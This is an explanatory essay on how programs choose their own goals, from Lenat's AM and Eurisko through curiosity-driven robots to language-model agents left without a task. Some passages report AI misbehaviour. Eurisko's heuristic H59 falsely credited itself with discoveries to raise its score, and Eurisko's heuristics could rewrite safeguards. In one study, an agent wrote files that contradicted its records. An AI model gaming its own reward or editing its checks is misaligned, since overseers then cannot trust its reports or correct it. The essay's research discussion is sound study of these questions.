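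Lenat added 146 concepts from the game by hand and gave Eurisko a conventional fleet to start from. Eurisko altered the fleet, ran simulated battles between versions, and looked for rules that would explain why one had won. It also adjusted the worth of each component, lowering energy guns from an initial 500 to 100 because players could buy enough armour to make a ship immune to them.

Most human players brought about 20 large ships, each with one enormous gun. Eurisko's 1981 fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical battle, Eurisko lost 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and its opponent lost five. That left 81 ships against 15, and the opponent lost the rest within a few more exchanges. Eurisko won the national tournament, although neither Lenat nor anyone else on the project had played the game before. The organisers changed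 the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with a fleet of mostly fast, unarmoured ships.

Many of the program's discoveries were loopholes. Under the rules, a hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 82 fell to 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough.

Lenat estimated that he deserved about 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko about 40%. He checked the results every morning, deleted heuristics he considered invalid and rewarded ones he liked. He said that Eurisko came up with all the innovative designs and recognised the importance of most of them, and that neither of them could have won alone. The percentages are only his impression, since he did not compare this run with one in which Eurisko ran without his intervention.

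The tournament is also a less open-ended case than AM. Lenat used a cursor to point Eurisko to the topic of games, and he gave it the goal of winning. Eurisko chose what to investigate in pursuit of that goal and could judge its choices by the results of simulated battles. AM could judge a concept only by its own measures of interest.

### A heuristic that took the credit

One of the first heuristics that Eurisko wrote, H59, soon had a worth of almost 999, the maximum. Lenat and his colleagues could not see why it was rated so highly until they watched it run. Heuristics gained worth from the discoveries credited to them, and H59, which discovered nothing itself, added its name to the list of discoverers whenever Eurisko made a valuable new conjecture.

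This was hard to prevent, because heuristics could change any part of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard that Lenat added. He finally put a small part of the code where the rest of the program could not modify it.

Eurisko comes closer than AEGIS to passing Deutsch's test of revisable objectives, because it could rewrite many of its own rules for deciding what to do. But H59 shows a difficulty with the test. A program that can revise the rules that measure its success needs some further standard to tell an improvement from a trick. Eurisko had no standard for recognizing H59 as a trick, so a person had to supply one.

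### How much of the choosing was AM's?

AM's critics doubted that anyone could tell from Lenat's account what had produced its results. In *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology*, Ritchie and Hanna (1984) call the program's techniques "somewhat obscure in spite of the impressive performance". Using AM as an example, they argue that researchers build large, impressive programs without clearly stating the theory behind them, which gives others little to build on.

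The introduction, as reprinted in *AM* (1990), describes how a program's success can mislead. A researcher publishes a program with a written explanation of how it works. The program's success seems to confirm the explanation, even if the program does not match it in detail, so nobody tests the explanation in any other way.

Lenat's own thesis is inconsistent about whether AM had help in its best run. *Results* describes AM as working alone, but the task list for that run includes three methods the user supplied, for finding square roots, factorings and divisors. AM had defined all three operations itself, but its own methods were very slow. The user did not choose AM's topics, so the help does not show that the agenda was a sham. But AM reached prime numbers through divisors, and a slower method would have given it fewer examples to learn from in the time it had.

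In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown (1984) replied with a new explanation of AM's success, which Lenat had already given in his paper on Eurisko. They attributed much of the success to Lisp, the programming language in which AM stored its concepts. AM defined each concept with a short piece of Lisp code and made new concepts by editing that code. Because Lisp is closely tied to mathematics, a small edit to the code for one useful concept often produced the code for another.

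For example, one kind of edit makes an operation's two inputs the same. It turns AM's multiplication operation, "x times y", into squaring, "x times x", and turns addition into doubling. It also turns "x is a member of the set y" into "x is a member of itself", which AM found to be always false, so not every edit was useful. But enough of them were to keep the program supplied with good topics.

The explanation also accounts for AM's stall. AM built its later concepts out of earlier ones, so their definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page. Long definitions are much harder to find by making small, uninformed changes. With 20 symbols, for example, there are 8,000 sequences of three but about 10 trillion sequences of ten. Lenat wrote that, seen this way, it looked "much more like a fluke that AM worked". He also conceded that AM's discovery of arithmetic means little, because he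 had given it the concept of a collection that allows repeats, which is the natural way to represent the inputs to arithmetic.

This reply concedes much to the critics. In 1976 Lenat had credited AM's success to its heuristics, but by 1983 he gave a large share of the credit to the notation, so his original explanation was at least incomplete. Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a success in its behaviour but a "methodological failure", because nobody did the follow-up studies to find out why it worked and why it stopped. Haase's *Discovery Systems* (1987) gives Lenat more credit for trying, since AI researchers usually moved on from a program after showing a handful of examples.

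Lisp helps to explain why so many of the available topics were good, but AM still had to choose among them. When it picked at random from the top 20 tasks, with the same Lisp and the same heuristics, its major discoveries took three times as long. The ranking therefore mattered, though less than the list of discoveries might suggest. Lenat supplied the starting concepts, the heuristics and the rules for rating reasons. AM used them to rate concepts that Lenat had not given it, changed the ratings based on what it found, and decided what to study next.

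### Where the score stops working

AM partly answers the objection that a program can form goals only about things its designer put into its vocabulary. At first, AM could not have the goal of studying primes, because it had no short way to refer to them. Once it created the concept, it could add "find examples of primes" to its agenda.

A critic could correctly point out that primes were in AM's goal space from the beginning, since they can be defined in Lisp using the concepts Lenat supplied. But by that standard, so was almost everything else in elementary number theory, including the rational numbers, which AM never found. A program may be able to reach only a small part of an enormous goal space in practice. AM could reach concepts that were a few short edits away from ones it had already rated interesting.

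Lenat expected to have to add the concepts of continuity and infinity to AM's vocabulary before it could do more advanced mathematics, just as he had given it points and lines for geometry. Eurisko could sometimes extend its own vocabulary. When it was designing computer chips, its list of each device's parts became too long to be useful, so it replaced the list with separate slots for gates, wires and other kinds of part. But people had supplied the concepts of a gate and a wire.

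AM is therefore a good counterexample to the claim that only a general intelligence can decide what is worth investigating. It was a narrow program, and it used a hand-written score to direct its own research for about an hour at a time. Later programs learned their scores from experience, or used language models to judge what is interesting. AM's score was useful only while its heuristics could still turn old concepts into good new ones, and the program could not use it to judge whether elementary mathematics was worth studying.

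## Deciding what to learn: curiosity and self-set goals

AM chose its topics using interest scores that Lenat had written by hand. A program can also choose what to learn based on its own uncertainty and errors. The simplest case is *active learning*, in which a program that sorts items into classes picks which items a person should label.

Suppose a program sorts photographs of parcels into damaged and undamaged, and an employee has time to label one more photograph. The program gives parcel 1 a 98% chance of being damaged, parcel 2 a 55% chance and parcel 3 a 10% chance. The simplest rule is to choose the parcel whose probability p is closest to one half, meaning the smallest |p − 0.5|. The three values are 0.48, 0.05 and 0.40, so the program chooses parcel 2. Labels for the other two would probably only confirm its predictions.

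Asking in this way can greatly reduce the number of tests a program needs. Suppose 1,000 boxes are lined up in order of weight, and those above some unknown limit crush whatever is under them. A program that always tests the box it is least sure about starts in the middle and halves the range with each test, so it finds the limit in ten tests. Ten tests on randomly picked boxes would leave about 170 boxes in doubt on average.

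A one-line rule can make this kind of choice, so deciding what to learn does not, in this minimal sense, require general intelligence. But the rule works best on tidy data. *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) points out that engineers developed active learning for clean, well-prepared datasets, which a robot's surroundings do not provide. Even the parcel program has trouble if some photographs are too blurred for anyone to judge. Its estimates for those photographs stay near one half however many labels it gets, so it keeps requesting more labels for them.

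### Curiosity as prediction error

A robot has no stack of photographs to choose from and has to act to get new experience. To make it explore, researchers give it an *intrinsic motivation*, a reward that the robot computes from its own state and not from success at an outside task. The usual starting point is a *world model*, a part of the program that predicts what the robot will observe after a given action. The simplest curiosity reward is the size of the model's mistake:

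r_int = (what happened − what the model predicted)²

The program adds this to any reward from an outside task:

r = r_ext + β × r_int

Here β sets how much curiosity counts. Reinforcement learning finds the actions that bring the most reward. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, stresses that the same learning process works whether the reward is intrinsic or not, so building a curious machine is a matter of defining the right reward. He counts AM's measures of interest as an early version of the idea.

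The robot earns this reward wherever its model predicts badly. In theory, the model improves there with experience, the reward disappears, and the robot moves on its own to somewhere it cannot yet predict. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed an early version of this reward, described the robot as getting "bored".

*Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) notes that in a partly random world, a program that seeks out its own prediction errors will concentrate on the random parts, because its model keeps making mistakes there without improving. Oudeyer and his co-authors give the example of a robot that keeps running into a wall at speed. The bounce obeys the laws of mechanics, but predicting it would take perfect knowledge of the robot's body and the wall. Researchers now usually call this the *noisy-TV problem*, after an agent that finds a television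 showing static and never leaves.

### Learning progress

Schmidhuber's remedy was to reward the improvement in the predictions, and not the error itself. He added a second module that estimates how reliable the world model is in each situation. The program then tries to maximise

E[ ΔC₁ + γΔC₂ + γ²ΔC₃ + … ]

where ΔC₁ is the next improvement in the model's estimated reliability, ΔC₂ is the one after that, and E means the average over what might happen. The discount γ is a number below 1 that makes later improvements count for less. Static earns nothing under this rule, because the model's predictions of it never get better.

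The rate of improvement is now generally called *learning progress*, and a simple measure of it is the earlier error minus the current error. Suppose the warehouse robot can spend a quiet night on one of three tasks. Task A, which it has already learned, is predicting where a box lands when the gripper lets go. Task B is predicting how a soft bag sags when the gripper lifts it. Task C is predicting the static on a broken screen.

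| Task | Earlier error | Current error | Reward for prediction error | Reward for learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: falling box | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| B: soft bag | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| C: static | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

A robot that seeks prediction error picks C and stays with it, while one that seeks learning progress picks B. If the error on B later levels off at 0.20, progress there falls to zero and the second robot looks for something else.

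The subtraction measures learning only when both errors come from the same kind of activity. If the robot compared its latest error with the one before, switching from C to A would cut its error from 0.50 to 0.05. That would count as progress of 0.45, three times its progress on B, although it had learned nothing. Oudeyer and his co-authors found this flaw in earlier designs, which would have pushed a robot to keep changing activities. Their design, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, keeps a separate record of errors for each region of the robot's experience. It starts with a single region and splits a region in two once it holds a certain number of examples, choosing the split that makes the examples on each side as alike as possible. Within a region, it averages about 25 recent errors and compares the result with the same average 15 attempts earlier. It uses averages because a lucky run of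 guesses about static can look like progress.

A task that is still too hard for the robot also scores zero on learning progress, just as static does. The robot's error on such a task might stay at 0.70 for weeks. The robot in Oudeyer's design therefore typically takes 35% of its actions at random, so that it may retry activities it has neglected.

### Three tests of learning progress

Schmidhuber's test used an artificial world with 100 states, in which some reactions were random and others predictable. The model's error on the predictable reactions fell up to ten times faster than when the program explored at random.

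Oudeyer and colleagues tested their design on a simulated two-wheeled robot in a room with a toy. The robot chose a speed for each wheel and the pitch of a sound, then predicted how far away the toy would be afterwards. Sounds in one pitch band made the toy jump to the robot, so the distance was easy to predict. Sounds in another made the toy stop, so the distance depended on the robot's movements. Sounds in the remaining band made the toy move at random. The robot had no advance information about the bands. It tried everything for about 250 actions, then concentrated on the easy band, then on the harder one, and largely ignored the random one. Over 100 repetitions, it learned the harder band about 2.6 times as fast as a robot that acted at random. It also learned faster than a robot that always chose the action with the largest expected error.

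They then put a real robot dog, Sony's AIBO, on a baby's play mat with one toy it could bite and another it could bash. In one run it first moved its head about, then bit and bashed in all directions, and later aimed its bites and bashes at the right toys. They also ran 200 simulations based on recordings from the real robot. The simulated robot went through a period of regularly biting the right toy in every simulation, and of regularly bashing the other in 78%. In 34%, it went through the whole expected sequence, from looking around to well-aimed biting and bashing.

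Nobody had rewarded the robot dog for biting, but its designers had given it movements for biting and bashing, a sensor that detected something in its mouth, and another that detected something swinging in front of it. None of its three sensors detected colour, so it could hardly have become interested in the toys' colours.

Learning Progress Monitoring, a more recent method from *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025), applies the idea to neural networks that work from camera images. One network predicts the next observation, and another predicts the error the first would have made before its latest update. The reward is the predicted old error minus the actual new one, both on a logarithmic scale. The paper tests the method in a simulated maze with 2,176 places to visit. In one version a wall displayed random pixels, and in another the agent saw a random photograph whenever it chose to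 do nothing. The method visited more places than any rival in both versions (1,434 and 1,340). Without noise, a method that rewards novelty did slightly better.

Hou and colleagues also used a simulated car in a valley, and gave it an extra action that froze the car and filled its sensors with random numbers, like a remote control for a noisy television. They divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and counted how many each method visited. A well-known method based on prediction error visited 91% of the cells without the extra action and 13% with it. Learning Progress Monitoring visited 77% without it and 67% with it. It ranked fifth of seven methods when there was no noise, so seeking progress seems most useful when the world is partly unlearnable, as a real warehouse would be.

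### The autotelic loop

The robots in these tests decide what to learn without aiming for a particular result. The robot dog is more likely to bite when biting improves its predictions, but it has no goal such as "get the toy into my mouth". *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Colas, Karch and colleagues (2022), therefore separates rewards for better prediction from rewards for reaching goals that the agent has set itself. An *autotelic agent* is a learning agent that sets its own goals, represents them and rewards itself for reaching them. Each goal consists of a compact description and a function that measures whether the agent has achieved it.

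The survey sets out the agent's procedure as a loop. Suppose the warehouse robot is practising sliding bottles along a table marked in centimetres:

1. **Start up.** The robot begins with an empty memory, a goal space and a goal sampler, which picks goals. It also has a reward function and an untrained *policy*, the rule that chooses an action for a given situation and goal.
2. **Observe.** The bottle stands at the 0 cm mark.
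3. **Sample a goal.** The sampler picks "bottle at 40 cm".
4. **Attempt it.** The robot pushes the bottle, which stops at 25 cm.
5. **Store what happened.** The whole sequence of situations and actions goes into memory.
6. **Relabel.** The robot takes past attempts from memory and treats some of the results as if they had been the goals. The push failed as an attempt at 40 cm, but it is a perfect example of how to reach 25 cm.
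7. **Compute the reward.** The reward is 1 if the bottle is within 2 cm of the goal and 0 otherwise. The push earns 0 for the original goal and 1 for the relabelled one.
8. **Update the policy.** Reinforcement learning makes the robot more likely to push in the same way the next time its goal is 25 cm.
9. **Update the goals.** More advanced agents also adjust how they describe goals and how they measure success.
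10. **Update the sampler.** The robot revises its preferences among goals and returns to step 2.

Relabelling lets the robot learn from almost every attempt, including the failures, which make up most of its early experience.

The sampler often uses learning progress, now measured by success instead of prediction error. Suppose the robot's success rate has risen from 30% to 45% with bottles, fallen from 80% to 75% with soft bags, and stayed at 98% with crates. Many agents use the size of the change in either direction, because a falling success rate means that a skill needs practice again. The changes here are 0.15, 0.05 and 0, so a robot that chooses in proportion to them practises with bottles 75% of the time, with bags 25% of the time, and never with crates.

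Colas and colleagues call an agent autotelic as soon as it picks its own goals, even if its designer has fixed everything else about them. The two columns below show how much this can vary:

| Part of the agent | Simple autotelic agent | Most advanced autotelic agents |
|---|---|---|
| How to reach a goal | the agent learns it | the agent learns it |
| Which goal to practise next | the agent picks, sometimes at random | the agent learns to pick |
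| How to describe goals, and which ones are valid | the designer decides | the agent learns from what it has seen |
| What counts as success | the designer decides | the agent learns a measure |
| What makes a goal worth practising | the designer decides | the designer decides |

Most of the agents in the survey are close to the simple end. In *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (Nisioti, Masquil and colleagues, 2022), for example, agents draw their goals at random from a fixed list. Other agents build a goal space from images of situations they have already been in, which mostly limits them to variations on those situations. An agent called IMAGINE can set goals outside its experience by recombining words. If it has learned about growing plants and grasping red things, it can set itself the goal of growing a red thing without ever having seen that happen. The last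 row of the table is the same for both kinds, since somebody has to write the rule that selects for progress, novelty or moderate difficulty.

### Choosing among 25,000 goals

Measuring progress is easy with three kinds of object and hard with thousands of goals. If the agent practises each goal only a few times, it has too little data to tell whether it is improving. Researchers have often dealt with this by sorting similar goals into groups by hand. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, replace the groups with a small language model that learns to predict the agent's chance of success at any goal. Because the model represents goals with similar meanings in similar ways, practice at one goal also changes its predictions for related ones. The program keeps old copies of the predictor and calculates

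progress(g) = | C_now(g) − C_then(g) |

where C(g) is the predicted chance of succeeding at goal g. The agent chooses goals in proportion to this number. It also makes some choices at random, all of them at first and 20% by the end.

The test took place in Little-Zoo, a text-based world where the agent can pick things up and combine them. It needs water to grow a plant, a plant to grow a herbivore and a herbivore to grow a carnivore. Of the 25,000 goals in the test, 80% were impossible because something the agent would need was missing, and only 0.1% involved carnivores. An agent that chose evenly among them would waste about 400,000 of its 500,000 attempts on impossible goals and spend about 500 on carnivores.

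Gaven and colleagues trained agents with four methods of choosing goals, eight times each. MAGELLAN was the only method that reached a success rate of at least 90% in every category without using hand-made groups of goals. An agent that tracked its progress on each goal separately never mastered the carnivore goals. On goals not practised in training, MAGELLAN's predicted chance of success had an average error of 0.11, compared with 0.53 for the agent that tracked goals separately.

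An agent with hand-made groups of goals learned faster than MAGELLAN, but its designers had helped it a great deal by putting all the impossible goals in a separate group, so the agent could dismiss them together.

The language model had only 248 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Before training, its internal representation of the goals showed no visible division between possible and impossible ones. After training, it separated the two well and also grouped the possible goals by kind. When the researchers left the model's parameters unchanged and trained only a small network on top of it, the results were poor. So most of what the agent knew about which goals were worth trying came from practice in Little-Zoo rather than from a broad understanding of the world. MAGELLAN is therefore good evidence that a narrow program can choose sensibly among thousands of goals if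 people supply the goals and a test for success.

### Thirty hours without a task

In an October 2026 experiment, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues put 13 copies of an AI coding assistant on separate simulated islands for 30 hours each (*Is this machine playing?*, 2026). Every island had hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agents had no task, reward or formula for progress, though a text file described them as curious and easily bored. They climbed, stacked cubes, drew figures on the ground and tried bowling. The language model behind them, Claude Opus 4.7, did not change during the experiment, so they could learn only by writing notes for later sessions.

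The researchers then gave each agent four one-hour tasks and compared them with 13 agents that had no notes. The experienced agents put an average of 10.3 objects on the island's highest point, compared with 3.5 for the newcomers. Eight experienced agents built more than two five-block towers, compared with two newcomers. The two groups did about equally well at building a single tall tower. Six agents had also discovered that a block flies much higher when thrown mid-jump, which the simulator's designers had not known. When the researchers deleted every mention of this from one agent's notes, the time it needed to throw a block onto the high point rose from 60 seconds to 19 minutes.

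Notes could also do harm. One agent wrongly noted that it could not reliably stack blocks by placing them, and it built taller towers after the researchers removed the note.

The experiment provides little evidence about narrow programs, because Claude Opus 4.7 is a general-purpose model. It does show that an agent can learn useful things from activities it chooses itself, without a formula for progress. Cloos and colleagues contrast this with earlier systems, in which an engineered signal still defined progress. However, their agents' tendency to explore also came from people, who wrote the file describing the agents as curious and trained the model that read it.

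### Who chose curiosity?

An autotelic agent does, to some extent, choose what it cares about. Nobody tells the warehouse robot to practise with bottles tonight, and its designer may not be able to predict that it will. The robot chooses freely within its goal space, in the sense that its own record of successes and failures determines which goal it picks.

But all these choices serve a preference for learning progress, which the robot did not choose. The test that separated the mouse's final goal from its subgoal also works here. Suppose an experimenter greases the bottles so that practice no longer improves the robot's success rate. The sampler soon stops picking bottles, which means it was picking them for the sake of progress. The policy, however, is rewarded only for reaching the goal it has been given, such as getting a bottle to 40 cm. The robot as a whole therefore pursues each goal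 for its own sake during an attempt, but drops it when practice no longer brings progress.

The robot would have behaved differently with a different preference. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) compares several preferences, including *empowerment*, which measures how much an agent's actions can affect what happens next. At a crossroads where four moves lead to four different places, empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. At a dead end, one move leads back and the other three leave the agent where it is, so there are only two possible results and empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. An agent that prefers empowerment would tend to stand at crossroads and might stay in a small area with many options, while one that seeks progress would go off and practise. The designer decides between these behaviours by choosing the formula.

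Some programs adjust how much curiosity counts. Agent57, a game-playing program from DeepMind, chooses a balance between curiosity and the game's score before each round of training. Colas and colleagues suggest that one could see this as an agent defining its own reward. However, Agent57 evaluates each balance by the resulting game scores, so the game's score still determines which balance it chooses.

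The usual reply is that people did not choose to be curious either. Belikov notes that nature does not define a reward function for living things, so evolution must have given them some intrinsic preferences. Colas and colleagues trace people's drive to discover new skills to a process that favoured reproductive success. People also seem to share these robots' preference. Gaven and colleagues cite several experiments in which people who were free to choose among learning activities used their own progress as a guide. A robot's reward need not come from outside the robot, either. Barto points out that an animal computes its reward signals in its own nervous system, and a robot can likewise compute its curiosity reward on board.

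As with the regress of rules, a preference that came from outside does not rule out a real choice. Curiosity in animals does not seem to depend on general intelligence. In an experiment that Belikov describes, bumblebees, which have about a million neurons, rolled small balls around for no reward. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026) starts from the observation that animals structure their experience even without a task or a reward, and uses fruit flies to test which intrinsic objectives best explain such behaviour.

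The reply still leaves a difference between robots and people. A person inherits many preferences and can use some of them to criticise others. A student who gets better at a video game every day may still decide it is a waste of her time. A robot that seeks only learning progress has no other preference to weigh against it, so it cannot conclude that it should be less curious. This difference would remain even if evolution had designed the robot, because it concerns how many preferences an agent has and whether it can revise them. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which an agent is fully autonomous only if its criteria for success arise from its own organisation. By that standard, intrinsic motivation is progress, but no machine is fully autonomous yet.

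The same lack of other preferences limits how well such a robot can choose. Learning progress can be as high for a useless skill as for a useful one. The robot might spend a month getting steadily better at spinning bottles on their necks instead of learning to handle the soft bags that the owner is about to stock. In a warehouse, a designer can prevent this by leaving bottle-spinning out of the goal space. In an open world, nobody can list all the pointless things a robot might learn, so some researchers now ask a language model which tasks are worth attempting.

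## Self-set goals in general-purpose language models

Developers train language models on an enormous amount of human writing, including what people say about which activities are useful and which are dull. Such a model might therefore recognise that a task like spinning bottles on their necks is pointless, even if no designer had thought to rule it out.

### A judge of what is interesting

The need for such a judge grows with the goal space, and language makes that space very large. Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents*, give two reasons for stating goals in words. A goal stored as a picture of a garden includes the colour of the sky, which the agent can't control, whereas "go to the garden" leaves it out. An agent can also recombine words into new goals, as IMAGINE did. But an agent with limited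 time can try only a fraction of the goals it can express. Teodorescu and colleagues suggest common-sense knowledge could help steer it.

In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) built a program that uses a language model to help choose an agent's tasks. The program weights each task by the agent's learning progress. It then gives the language model a description of the environment and a list of tasks the agent already does well, and prompts it to identify which other tasks are interesting. The program multiplies the weight of each task the model labels boring by 0.001, then picks tasks with probability proportional to their final weights.

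Suppose the warehouse robot's learning progress is 0.15 at spinning bottles and 0.10 at handling soft bags. It would spend 60% of its practice on spinning if learning progress were the only factor. If the language model labels spinning as boring, the weight for spinning falls to 0.00015, and the robot spends more than 99.8% of its practice on bags.

Zhang and colleagues tried this in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of the game Minecraft in which an agent gathers materials and makes tools. They counted 15 tasks as interesting and added 90 boring ones, which repeated an interesting task with a different number, such as collecting five pieces of wood. They also added 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. A second test used BabyAI, a small grid of rooms with 1,364 tasks. They trained agents with three ways of choosing tasks, ten times each, and counted a task as learned if the agent succeeded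 at least 20% of the time:

| How the program chose tasks | Crafter: tasks learned, out of 105 possible | Crafter: interesting tasks learned, out of 15 | BabyAI: tasks learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| By learning progress | 55 | 9 | 4 |
| By learning progress and the language model's judgement | 82 | 14 | 8 |

The language model's judgement clearly helped. The agent that used it even learned more of the boring tasks, which it hardly ever practised, presumably because an agent that is good at collecting wood can also collect five pieces of it.

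It is less clear that judging the tasks required much breadth. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the language model with an "oracle" that already had the right answers, the agent did about as well. In the main Crafter test, a programmer could have got the same answers from a one-line rule, "skip any task that only changes the number". But that rule would have failed in two further tests, where the boring tasks were synonyms, such as "gather wood" for "collect wood", or combinations of two interesting tasks. The language model's breadth let it handle both, so the designers didn't have to write a new rule for each kind of boring task.

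In a simulated kitchen, Zhang and colleagues prompted GPT-4 with what an agent could and could not yet do, and it generated tasks, such as slicing a potato, and code to check whether the agent had succeeded. GPT-4, rather than the designers, therefore determined which goals were valid and what counted as success. The agent learned more tasks this way than with the two other methods, but those were easy to beat because they used random tasks, such as breaking an egg, then putting a potato in the sink and slicing some bread.

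A later system, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), has a model write the code for each new practice environment. Models are often better at judging ideas than at coming up with them, so in a second check, a model compares each new task with the most similar earlier ones and judges whether it is interestingly different.

People still chose the purpose. The prompt in OMNI states that the ultimate goal is "to learn as many interestingly different skills as possible", and the language model was left to judge only which skills counted as interestingly different.

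### A two-line rule for a broad model

In OMNI, a language model guides a narrow learner. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, did the reverse and used a very simple rule to guide a language model that sets its own programming exercises. One model plays both teacher and pupil:

1. As the proposer, the model receives a few of its earlier exercises and writes a program and an input that differ from them.
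2. The computer runs the program. It rejects programs that crash, use unsafe functions or give different results on two runs. Otherwise, the result becomes the correct answer.
3. As the solver, the same model receives part of the exercise and works out the rest. It may have to predict the program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or reconstruct a program from examples.
4. The computer checks the solver's answers, and the solver earns 1 for each correct one.
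5. The proposer earns a reward that depends on how often the solver succeeded. Training then adjusts the model in both roles.

The proposer's reward is

r = 0 if the solver always or never succeeds; otherwise r = 1 − success rate

If the solver succeeds in 2 of 8 tries, its success rate is 0.25 and the proposer receives a reward of 0.75. If it succeeds in 6, the reward is 0.25. The reward is zero if the solver succeeds every time or never, because it would learn little from an exercise that is trivial or hopeless. The reward is highest, at 0.875, when the solver succeeds only once in 8 tries, although Zhao and colleagues describe the formula as favouring moderate difficulty.

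The rule measures difficulty, not improvement, so it has a version of the noisy-TV problem. The check in step 2 excludes programs with random results, but a program could still scramble a number so thoroughly that the solver can only guess whether the result is odd or even. The solver would be right about half the time, and the proposer would keep earning about 0.5 for exercises from which the solver learns nothing.

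The method still worked well. A model with 7 billion parameters started from a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and raised its average score on standard coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. The best earlier model of its kind, which had trained on tens of thousands of problems chosen by people, scored 48.6. The new model's mathematics score rose by 15.2 points, although it had set itself only programming exercises.

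The reward rule accounts for only a little of the proposer's ability to set useful exercises. In a trial with a related model, Zhao and colleagues stopped training the proposer and only prompted it for exercises. The average score fell by 1.4 points, from 46.8 to 45.4. It fell by 3 points when they stopped showing the proposer its earlier exercises. Most of the ability therefore seems to come from what the model already knew about programs, plus a request for variety.

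Larger models also gained more. The improvement was 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 for one with 7 billion and 13.2 for one with 14 billion. This fits the idea that a model with more knowledge sets itself better exercises, but larger models may learn more from the same exercises.

### Agents with no task

In both systems, people chose learning as the model's goal. Several researchers have instead left language models without a task to see what they would do.

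Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six leading models of the time, three times each. The prompt said, "You have no external task and can do what you want." Each run lasted ten cycles, and at the end of a cycle the agent left a note for itself to read in the next. It could store memories and send messages to a human operator, who usually only replied. The 18 runs fell into three groups:

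| Model | Carried out a project | Experimented on itself | Philosophised about its own nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

One o3 agent decided to study ant colonies. Some routing programs imitate the scent trails that ants leave along good paths, and the agent proposed adding a "negative pheromone" to mark bad ones. It worked out the mathematics, wrote a simulation it could not run, and found four bugs by reasoning through the code. A Gemini agent predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator, but it read its notes first instead and revised its experiment. The Opus agents all turned to questions about identity and consciousness.

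No designer had listed negative pheromones as a goal, but the prompt did push the agents in certain directions. It described them as designed for "continuous exploration" and existing in cycles. They had no files to work on and no world to explore, so their own memory and nature were among the few subjects available. The operator's answers also influenced them, for example when the Gemini agent asked what its purpose was.

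All six models received the same prompt, so the prompt cannot explain why o3 did projects and Opus did philosophy. Szeider attributes the patterns to training on human writing, and thinks training may have strongly biased GPT-5 and o3 towards completing tasks. That is plausible, but the experiment did not vary the training. Three runs per model is also a small sample, and low randomness settings made repeated runs more likely to agree. Grok 4 still did something different each time with its randomness set to zero.

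In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) built four sets of office records for agents to work on, covering a city budget, hospital staffing, a college course catalogue and waterway monitoring. Each set contained matters that needed attention, such as a pending review or a gap in the data. They ran ten models on each set with four different prompts, 15 times per combination, for a total of 2,400 runs of up to 50 steps. Three of the prompts let the agent choose what to do, as in "Do what you want." The fourth asked for a short summary of the files.

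With no task, the agents read the records in 96.9% of runs but produced a document or set themselves a task in only 18.7%. When they had to write the summary, 86% of runs produced something, but the agents read the records first in only half of them. Across nine of the models, agents mentioned at least one matter that needed attention in 72% of open-ended runs but worked on any of these matters in only 4.3%, so they evidently can notice that something is worth doing without adopting it as a goal.

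Some of this inaction may be a habit, because developers train assistants to follow requests. In 32.4% of the open-ended runs, the agent stated that it needed an instruction, though it had no way to ask for one. Changing the prompt to "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing" made little difference for the nine models. Results varied much more between models. The share of open-ended runs that produced something ranged from 0% for Gemma 3 12B to 90% for Apertus 8B, though more than half of Apertus's runs produced only generic text.

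Most of these models were small, and all were well behind the best models of 2026. When a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, replaced an older version under the "see what needs doing" prompt, it worked on one of the matters in 87% of its runs, but in 35% it also wrote a file that contradicted the records. The Claude agents that spent 30 hours on simulated islands were also busy, although their instructions described them as curious.

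Designers can influence how much an agent does unprompted. The long-running agents in *OpenLife* (2026) at first did little except react to messages. Their self-initiated activity stayed low as more agents joined, so the developers changed the system, partly by removing instructions that discouraged autonomy. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025), which describes an agent that sets its own tasks, argues that such agents appear to choose their own goals because their behaviour can look unbounded, even though their implementation is bounded. Any program with a large enough set of possible goals would give the same impression. The agents do select and generate goals in the ordinary sense, but it remains unclear whether any of these goals expresses a preference that belongs to the model and not to its instructions.

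### Do the models have consistent preferences?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such preferences by asking 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes. They used 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and presented each pair in both orders. They then tried to fit a utility function to each model's answers. Since a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, each outcome gets an average utility μ and a spread σ. The probability that the model chooses x over y is

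P(x over y) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) )

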